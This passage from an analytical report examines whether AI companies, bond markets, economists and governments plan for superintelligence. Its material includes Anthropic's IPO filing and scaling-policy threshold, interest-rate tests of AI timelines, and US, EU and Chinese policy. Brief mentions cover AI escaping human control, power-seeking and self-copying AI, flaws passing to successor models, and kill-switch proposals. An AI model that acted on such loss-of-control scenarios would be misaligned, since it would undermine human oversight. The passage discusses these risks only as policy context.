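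Anthropic's finances depend on continued revenue growth. If revenue stayed at $68 billion and Anthropic could spend only 56 percent of it on computing, it would be about $52 billion short each year and would run out of cash in two and a half years. Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, because customers pay mostly for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

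Anthropic's recent growth has come from AI that customers can already use. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier, and existing customers were spending around nine times as much as before. This demand helps explain Anthropic's large contracts for computing capacity. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A shortage like that would make long contracts attractive even to a company that expected only better office software.

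No customer can multiply its spending by nine every year, though, and a rival with a better model could take customers away. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original October filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's strategy, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, the plan depends on self-improvement, but not on Clark's maximalist version, in which an AI designs its successor alone. A rival could take Anthropic's customers if AI helped its engineers enough to release better models a few months sooner.

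Some of the total commitments may also be cancellable. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $250 billion or so "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Its obligation to SpaceX is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts that contract at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX had described an earlier version of the deal, at $1.25 billion a month, which either side could cancel on ninety days' notice. If the same notice period applies to the larger deal, Anthropic could leave by paying roughly $9 billion, and most of the $120.5 billion would be optional.

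The length of Anthropic's contracts is mild evidence that it is not planning mainly for an economy that nobody today could recognize. Its agreement with Amazon runs to April 2036, and it has taken a twenty-year lease at a Kentucky data center that the operator TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Amodei has said that AI better than Nobel Prize winners will probably exist long before either contract ends. It would be odd for a company planning mainly for an unrecognizable economy to commit to paying rent in 2045. But data center owners want long leases, and Anthropic may simply have accepted their terms.

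In its IPO filing, Anthropic presents very advanced AI as both an aim and a danger. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," the founders write in a letter to shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the risk factors, Anthropic warns that because AI now contributes to its own research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." A flaw could also pass from one model to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to CBS News. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

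### Safety thresholds as plans

AI companies' safety frameworks depend more directly on forecasts than their budgets do. Companies use these frameworks to specify in advance which model abilities would call for stronger precautions. Each of these thresholds is a signpost in Dewar's sense. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets one at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic would have no reason to include this threshold without the prospect of automated research.

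During 2026 Anthropic went from treating this threshold as a contingency to treating it as met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

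A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR estimates that progress is about 1.9 times its earlier rate and attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, which suggests that the call was close. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, that she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

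The November 10 amendment is stronger evidence than any interview because investors can sue over a false statement in a securities filing. In the amendment, Anthropic treats a forecast about its future models as enough to settle a current question in its safety policy. But the forecast is about faster research, and it could prove correct even if Anthropic never builds a superintelligence.

That month Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that it was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Some of the work, such as finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's own systems,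 would have been worth doing even without superintelligence, because thieves were a danger anyway.

Restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking ability in its safety framework, and it limited where researchers could run the model. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but they made up for about 85 percent of that drop by using more computing power on other models.

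Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a June paper, supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. A long pause is therefore a contingency for Anthropic that depends on its competitors' agreement.

A company could also keep its strongest models for its own use. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR described came from unreleased models, and that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

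Anthropic would find it hard to meet its contracts if it kept its best models internal for years. Customers would have only older models while rivals released new ones, so revenue would probably stop growing or fall. Even with flat revenue, the cash lasts only two and a half years. The policy could pay for itself only if the internal models earned a great deal in another way, perhaps by designing drugs that the company could license. A company with this policy would therefore be relying on AI much closer to superintelligence than its current business requires. Restricting releases for a few months would not create that dependence.

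### Suppliers, customers and everyone else

Some firms outside the AI laboratories now depend on Anthropic's growth. One financing company, which carries about $35 billion of debt, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt and could owe billions if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom therefore bears the risk that someone else's growth forecast is wrong, whether or not it believes superintelligence is coming.

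Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. They pay mostly by use, so a bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude can usually cut the bill as soon as the tool stops being worth the money. Its purchases show that it finds today's AI useful, but they reveal almost nothing about what it expects AI to be like in 2035.

Surveys of company boards mostly ask about nearer-term questions, but their results limit how many boards could be planning for superintelligence. In *Governance of AI* (2025), the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives worldwide. Thirty-one percent said AI was not on their board's agenda, and 66 percent said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of it. The first group of boards can't have been planning for superintelligence, and probably few in the second were. Boards have probably paid more attention to AI since then,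 after a year of rapid progress.

American companies' filings support the same conclusion. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 percent of large listed companies disclosed at least one material risk from AI, up from 12 percent in 2023. They most often mentioned damage to their reputation, followed by cybersecurity. These companies' lawyers have the same reasons as Anthropic's to list every serious danger, so a board that took superintelligence seriously would probably have mentioned it.

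## Do financial markets and economists expect explosive growth?

Long-term interest rates are some evidence of whether investors expect superintelligence. Repayment of a thirty-year loan to the US government would be worth little to lenders if people were vastly richer by the 2050s, and nothing if everyone were dead, so investors who expected either outcome would have less reason to lend. Bond prices are also better evidence than interviews in one respect, because investors lose more money when they are wrong.

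### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this idea into a test of AI timelines. People save partly to have money when they need it more. Someone who expects to be either much richer or dead in a few years has less reason to save today. If enough people think this way, people want to lend less and borrow more, so interest rates rise.

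The rate that matters is the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The simplest formula for it is the Ramsey rule, which appears in this form in the academic version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. If σ is low, people who expect to be rich later badly want to spend some of that wealth now, and only a high interest rate will stop them.

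With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, gives 31 percent. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2. Even with σ at 2, 30 percent growth gives a real rate of 16 percent, while real rates in the data that Chow and his co-authors examined never went above 5 percent.

Because the Ramsey rule treats growth as certain, Chow and colleagues built a model that allows for uncertainty. In it, transformative AI, meaning AI that matters as much as the industrial revolution did, has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. The model gives a thirty-year real interest rate of 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI and 5.9 percent with Ajeya Cotra's 2022 timelines. A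 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards, raises the rate by 13 percentage points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent, and they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

The 13-point figure applies to an investor who sees about a 13 percent chance of transformative AI every year for thirty years, which makes its arrival almost certain. Suppose an investor instead sees a 50 percent chance within five years, and otherwise expects no such AI before the bond matures. That investor would pay about half the usual price for a promise of money in thirty years, because there is a 50 percent chance the money will be nearly worthless. Halving the price raises the yield (the annual return to the buyer) by about 2.4 points. A 20 percent chance raises it by only about 0.8. Low rates are therefore strong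 evidence that investors don't consider a transformed world nearly certain, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

The thirty-year real rate had risen to roughly 2.5 percent by 2025. Some of that increase might reflect hopes or fears about AI, but rates also rise for other reasons. Chow and his co-authors attributed an earlier two-point rise, during 2022, mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

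### Objections to the test

Chow and his co-authors estimate that if long-term rates ought to be three percentage points higher, a correct bet against US government bonds alone is worth about $1 trillion. They doubt that professional investors would leave so much money unclaimed, though they accept that markets could be wrong. Perhaps few bond traders have ever considered explosive growth. But Chow and his co-authors also give examples of prices revealing surprising information. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian correctly identified lithium as a material in the new hydrogen bomb, because shares in lithium producers had risen 461 percent while shares in producers of other candidate materials had not moved.

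The lithium example offers limited reassurance because the bomb already existed and some people knew what was in it. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about growth in 2045, and a trader who is right about it may wait many years for other investors to agree.

Another objection is that the gains from AI may go to a small group. Everyone else would then have as much reason to save as before, or more if machines threatened their wages. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people influence asset prices more because they have more to invest, and that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit people widely.

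A later model by Caleb Maresca of New York University seriously challenges that reply. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca reports that growth can rise from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule, with the values used above, would give a rate of 12 percent. In Maresca's model, the wealth goes to people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may get poorer. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but low rates are clearly compatible with some kinds of boom. They are harder to reconcile with a widespread expectation of extinction, which would give everyone less reason to save.

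Believers may also stay out of the market because long bonds are a poor way to bet on AI. They can sell bonds short, which pays off if rates rise, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about doing so. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, and a trader whose position loses value in the meantime may have to close it early. Chow and his co-authors agree that the bet is risky. They answer that a believer could instead borrow at today's rates and spend the money, which works even if other investors never come to agree. If there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive next year, someone who borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5. Borrowing this way works for governments and large foundations, but most individuals can't borrow for thirty years at anything like the government's rate, so a few thousand convinced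 people might have little effect on that rate.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined how US government bond yields changed around AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They expected unusually large moves, some up and some down, if investors were learning about AI's future. Yields moved about as much as usual but tended to fall, by more than 0.12 percentage points on average.

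Andrews and Farboodi (2026) ran a much larger version of this test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using 30 model release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

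To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around them. Within 15 trading days on each side, the random sets rarely showed falls as large as those around the actual releases. This result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but with 30 days on each side, the corrected result was not significant.

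They then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

The direction is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if investors expect a boom. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The extreme outcome can be extinction or limitless abundance, since money loses its value in both. Multiplied by 30 releases, the reductions come to 1.47 and 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi concede that these figures seem surprisingly large. It would also be strange for investors to see an unexpectedly good AI model and conclude that the economy will grow more slowly.

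Other economists, including Maresca, have offered explanations that are consistent with faster growth. Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save much of them and so increase the supply of savings. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

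The release dates are a weakness of the study. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800, so the windows overlap heavily. Separating one release from the next requires assuming that each has much the same effect. Other news can also move yields within a window, and GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields still fell around the good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, though dropping some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

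They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. By "transformative" they mean having a large and lasting effect on living standards, which is a much lower threshold than superintelligence or 30 percent growth. Investors could react to new models because they think such an effect is possible, and still plan for an economy that resembles today's.

### What economists forecast

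*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. It is striking that AI company employees agreed with the other groups, though the sample included only 27 of them.

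Economists made these modest forecasts even though, on average, they gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, which closely resembles the one LEAP uses, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost. Economists who assumed this scenario still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent, with AI causing about half of the decline, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth.

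| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 25 years at that rate | Real interest rate by the Ramsey rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in every group | 2.5% | 1.9 times today's | 3.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 2.4 times | 4.5% |
| All experts, if AI progress is rapid | About 4% | 2.7 times | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | About 700 times | 31% |

*The last column uses ρ = 1 percent and σ = 1, and treats growth in output as growth in consumption.*

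Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better AI test scores may therefore do little to change economists' minds. Many economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

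The gap between 3.5 and 30 percent limits what can be inferred from interest rates. A bond investor who was certain of the rapid scenario, but agreed with the economists about its effects, would expect a real rate only one percentage point higher than in the ordinary forecast. Today's rates therefore can't show whether investors expect AGI, but they are better evidence that investors don't confidently expect it to bring widely shared explosive growth.

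The economists could be wrong in a way that past growth would not reveal, because earlier technologies did not do research. If AI can automate both production and the search for new ideas, each could speed up the other. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. The economists were also considerably less certain when they considered rapid progress. A pension fund could reasonably use 2.5 percent as its main assumption but would be unwise to treat 3.5 percent as the upper limit.

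### The Dallas Fed's singularity chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted US output per person since 1870, which has grown about 1.9 percent a year, and extended it to 2050 under several scenarios. Alongside ordinary growth, the chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* shows two extremes: a benign singularity that ends scarcity and sends output sharply upward, and one in which machines exterminate humanity and output drops to zero.

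The chart attracted attention because a central bank published it. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, remarked that it is rare for a central bank to model the economic effects of human extinction. "Model" is too strong a word, since Wynne and Derr themselves labeled both paths hypothetical, and Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither line came from any model or regression.

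They also wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme. They thought it more reasonable that AI would add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would leave output per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher. The views in the article are their own, not the bank's, and they proposed no preparations for either extreme. They did not treat the singularity as a planning assumption, and the chart is not evidence that the Federal Reserve treats it even as a contingency.

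### The fall in AI shares

Share prices are much harder to interpret than bond yields. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) reports that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

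Investors could have sold technology stocks during the Nasdaq's plunge while still believing in superintelligence. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), described worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. All of these are reasons to expect lower profits, however capable AI is. METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic on the same day as the plunge, and forecasters brought their dates forward the following week.

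A small change in expected growth can move a share's price a lot, even if investors never expected superintelligence. If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, its dividends grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a return of R, then its price in dollars is 1/(R − g). With R at 8 percent and g at 5 percent, the price is about $33. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, the price falls by a quarter, to $25.

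Greater optimism can cause the same fall in the share price. Suppose investors raise their growth forecast for the whole economy, including this company, by one point. If σ is 0.5, interest rates rise by two points under the Ramsey rule. R is now 10 percent and g is 6 percent, so the price is again $25. Chow and colleagues give this as one reason that share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines. Their other reason is that good news about profits raises prices while fear of extinction lowers them.

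Real bond yields could help separate the two cases, because they would rise sharply only in the second. But a rise would not prove that investors expected a singularity. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* describes a standard model in which people who expect ordinary productivity gains spend more right away, which raises inflation. A central bank might respond by raising interest rates.

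Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argue that big technology companies' capital spending implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty. But these companies hope to capture a large share of the gains, so they may expect to grow much faster than the economy.

The fall in share prices has a more direct effect on companies that still need to raise money. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and plans to sell shares to the public. If investors will pay a quarter less per share, a company must sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. A long slump could therefore force AI companies to build less, even if every investor still expected superintelligence.

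## Do governments plan for superintelligence?

In September 2026 the US government began calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", but few of its plans depend on superintelligence arriving. Official documents elsewhere sometimes discuss machines that outperform people at everything, usually as one of several possible futures. AI company employees, a few members of Congress and researchers outside government have made the strongest demands for laws that assume superintelligence is coming.

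### A new word for the same technology

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on September 29, 2026. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* says the order keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. The new term therefore covers ordinary software such as spam filters. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

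Trump's order contains no planning assumption about superintelligence. It would make just as much sense if no machine were ever going to outthink a research institute, and agencies could still buy the same software and enforce the same rules.

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that he wanted the change because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He then polled his followers on Truth Social, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name by "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today" rather than by a forecast.

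The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. This part of the order could have had larger effects, because many federal contracts, grant programs and reporting duties rely on the existing definition. A definition that required a machine to outperform people would make most of the government's current uses of the term wrong, but Congress would have little reason to change the law if the new definition still covered spam filters.

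The deadline was November 28, but no proposed definition was public by early December. Trump had meanwhile announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon require use of the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. If the rule took effect, a company selling a scheduling assistant might have to describe its product to investors as super intelligence. Company filings would then be weaker evidence of what companies expect, because they would contain required wording.

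### The Super Intelligence Force

The new vocabulary also makes government plans harder to interpret. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Its remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Because SI legally means AI, this would include plans that don't involve superintelligence, such as one for dealing with automated phone fraud.

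The task force's agenda mostly concerns existing systems. It will examine risks to banks, power, transport, farming and the water supply, and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton wants a process for reporting incidents such as one over the summer, when Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer companies are responsible for what their products do.

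At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk, the third of which could extend to superintelligence. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists that area as "model control and accountability". If the council examines how people might lose control of a much more capable system, the government will be treating superintelligence as a contingency. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Vice President JD Vance, a member of the task force, has said he read *AI 2027*.

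Executive Order 14409, an earlier order signed in June, is a clearer case of preparation. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Attackers already use AI, so the government would need these protections even if AI progress stopped.

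Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department, acting without a prepared plan, told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan website. The department was reacting to models already released, so the episode shows no more about the department's long-term expectations than the renaming does.

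### A Manhattan Project for AGI

At least one official American body has treated AGI as something the country can and must build. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. The panel described AGI as at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

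The commission's recommendation depends on two planning assumptions, that AGI is achievable and that reaching it first brings a lasting advantage. Without the second, the United States could let someone else pay for the research. But the commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the program. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project. Its aim, to speed up science with AI and the national laboratories' data, doesn't require AGI.

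### British and European scenarios

For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for 2030. In one, a large laboratory launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI disappoints its users and investors. Officials were meant to test policies against all five, so they were to plan for very capable AI as a contingency. If a policy failed only in the AGI scenario, planners could decide whether to fix that weakness.

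The most detailed European exercise comes from a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), not a government. Its researchers began with 25 factors that might shape AI's future and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no outcome. One is whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development. The nine factors allow 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into roughly ten types.

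These choices determine which futures a policymaker sees. For example, the researchers ruled out futures in which the United States and China enter a full arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not make AI such a high priority without it. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet the American commission had called for a race to AGI in 2024, when AI was far from automating research, so the discarded futures may be more plausible than they looked.

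European leaders have also made predictions that their institutions don't plan around. In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026. She was using the date rhetorically, since her argument for a budget flexible enough to respond to surprises works just as well if human-level AI takes decades.

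European regulation comes closer to planning for superintelligence than von der Leyen's speech did. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can follow a code of practice to comply with the Act. It lists loss of human control among the risks they should assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The EU thus treats one posthuman outcome as a contingency, and the rest of the code would be useful even if that outcome never happened.

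### China's plans

China's main published AI policy plans for widespread use of AI and does not depend on superintelligence. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of AI devices and agents: above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Meeting them requires cheap, reliable AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

Chinese leaders have mentioned general AI, but the term is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. A safety framework issued by a national standards committee in 2024 is more explicit, listing among future risks an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Superintelligence is at most a contingency in these documents, and they offer little support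 for the American commission's view that China is racing to AGI. Published plans would not reveal a secret program, however, which could look quite different.

### Proposals that take superintelligence as coming

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

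The bill's provisions differ in how likely superintelligence must be to justify them. Outlawing a machine that nobody can build does no harm, so the ban is reasonable even for a legislator who gives superintelligence a 1 percent chance. The pause would immediately stop companies from improving products that people want, so it is hard to justify unless superintelligence, or something nearly as dangerous, is a serious possibility soon.

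The bill has not become law and will expire when this Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it in January. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

More than 1,100 AI company employees made a milder request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They consider it likely enough that AI will speed up AI research to justify developing these tools now, but the letter doesn't say when anyone should use them. The administration has shown little interest. According to Mondaq, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on September 23 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation.

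Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block training as well as release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor.

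The 90-day waiting period in Amodei's outline would slow AI development proportionally more if research accelerated. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, the wait stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If automated research shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four months and cut the pace by three-quarters. Both estimates assume that companies can't do the next model's groundwork while they wait.

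Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Casar replied the same evening that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's proposals are an outline, not yet a bill, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were received coolly outside Anthropic.

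A strong AI law would need Republican votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to support the law. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, would take another seven senators and about 40 Republican members of the House. Wiblin expects large majorities for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, and possibly for whistleblower protections and for reporting incidents to Congress. All of these would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

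Wiblin also sees signs of support for "kill switches". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down their AI products, according to Freedom Bunker. Senate leaders of both parties were separately negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with appeals to federal courts. Both bills are contingency measures because they would give the government a power that it might never use.

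### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, says that proposals like Amodei's serve the companies making them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In August 2026 Sacks compared federal testing before release to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

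Sacks's most concrete objection is to a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, the same threshold as in the EU's law. Sacks thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for the largest companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold can cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and a small company could then cross the threshold with a model far behind the best. Legislators could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier advances.

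Compliance costs also favor large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover them with about three hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while the same bill might close a startup. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile commentary, adds that many potential auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Rules on who may license and pay auditors could reduce these conflicts of interest.

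The charge is weaker as an explanation of why people make these proposals. The government could use the blocking power Amodei proposes against Anthropic's next model as easily as against a competitor's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sells no AI, want far stricter rules than Amodei does. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, that would not be evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive. In 2025 Sacks himself called a superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, though he thought there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

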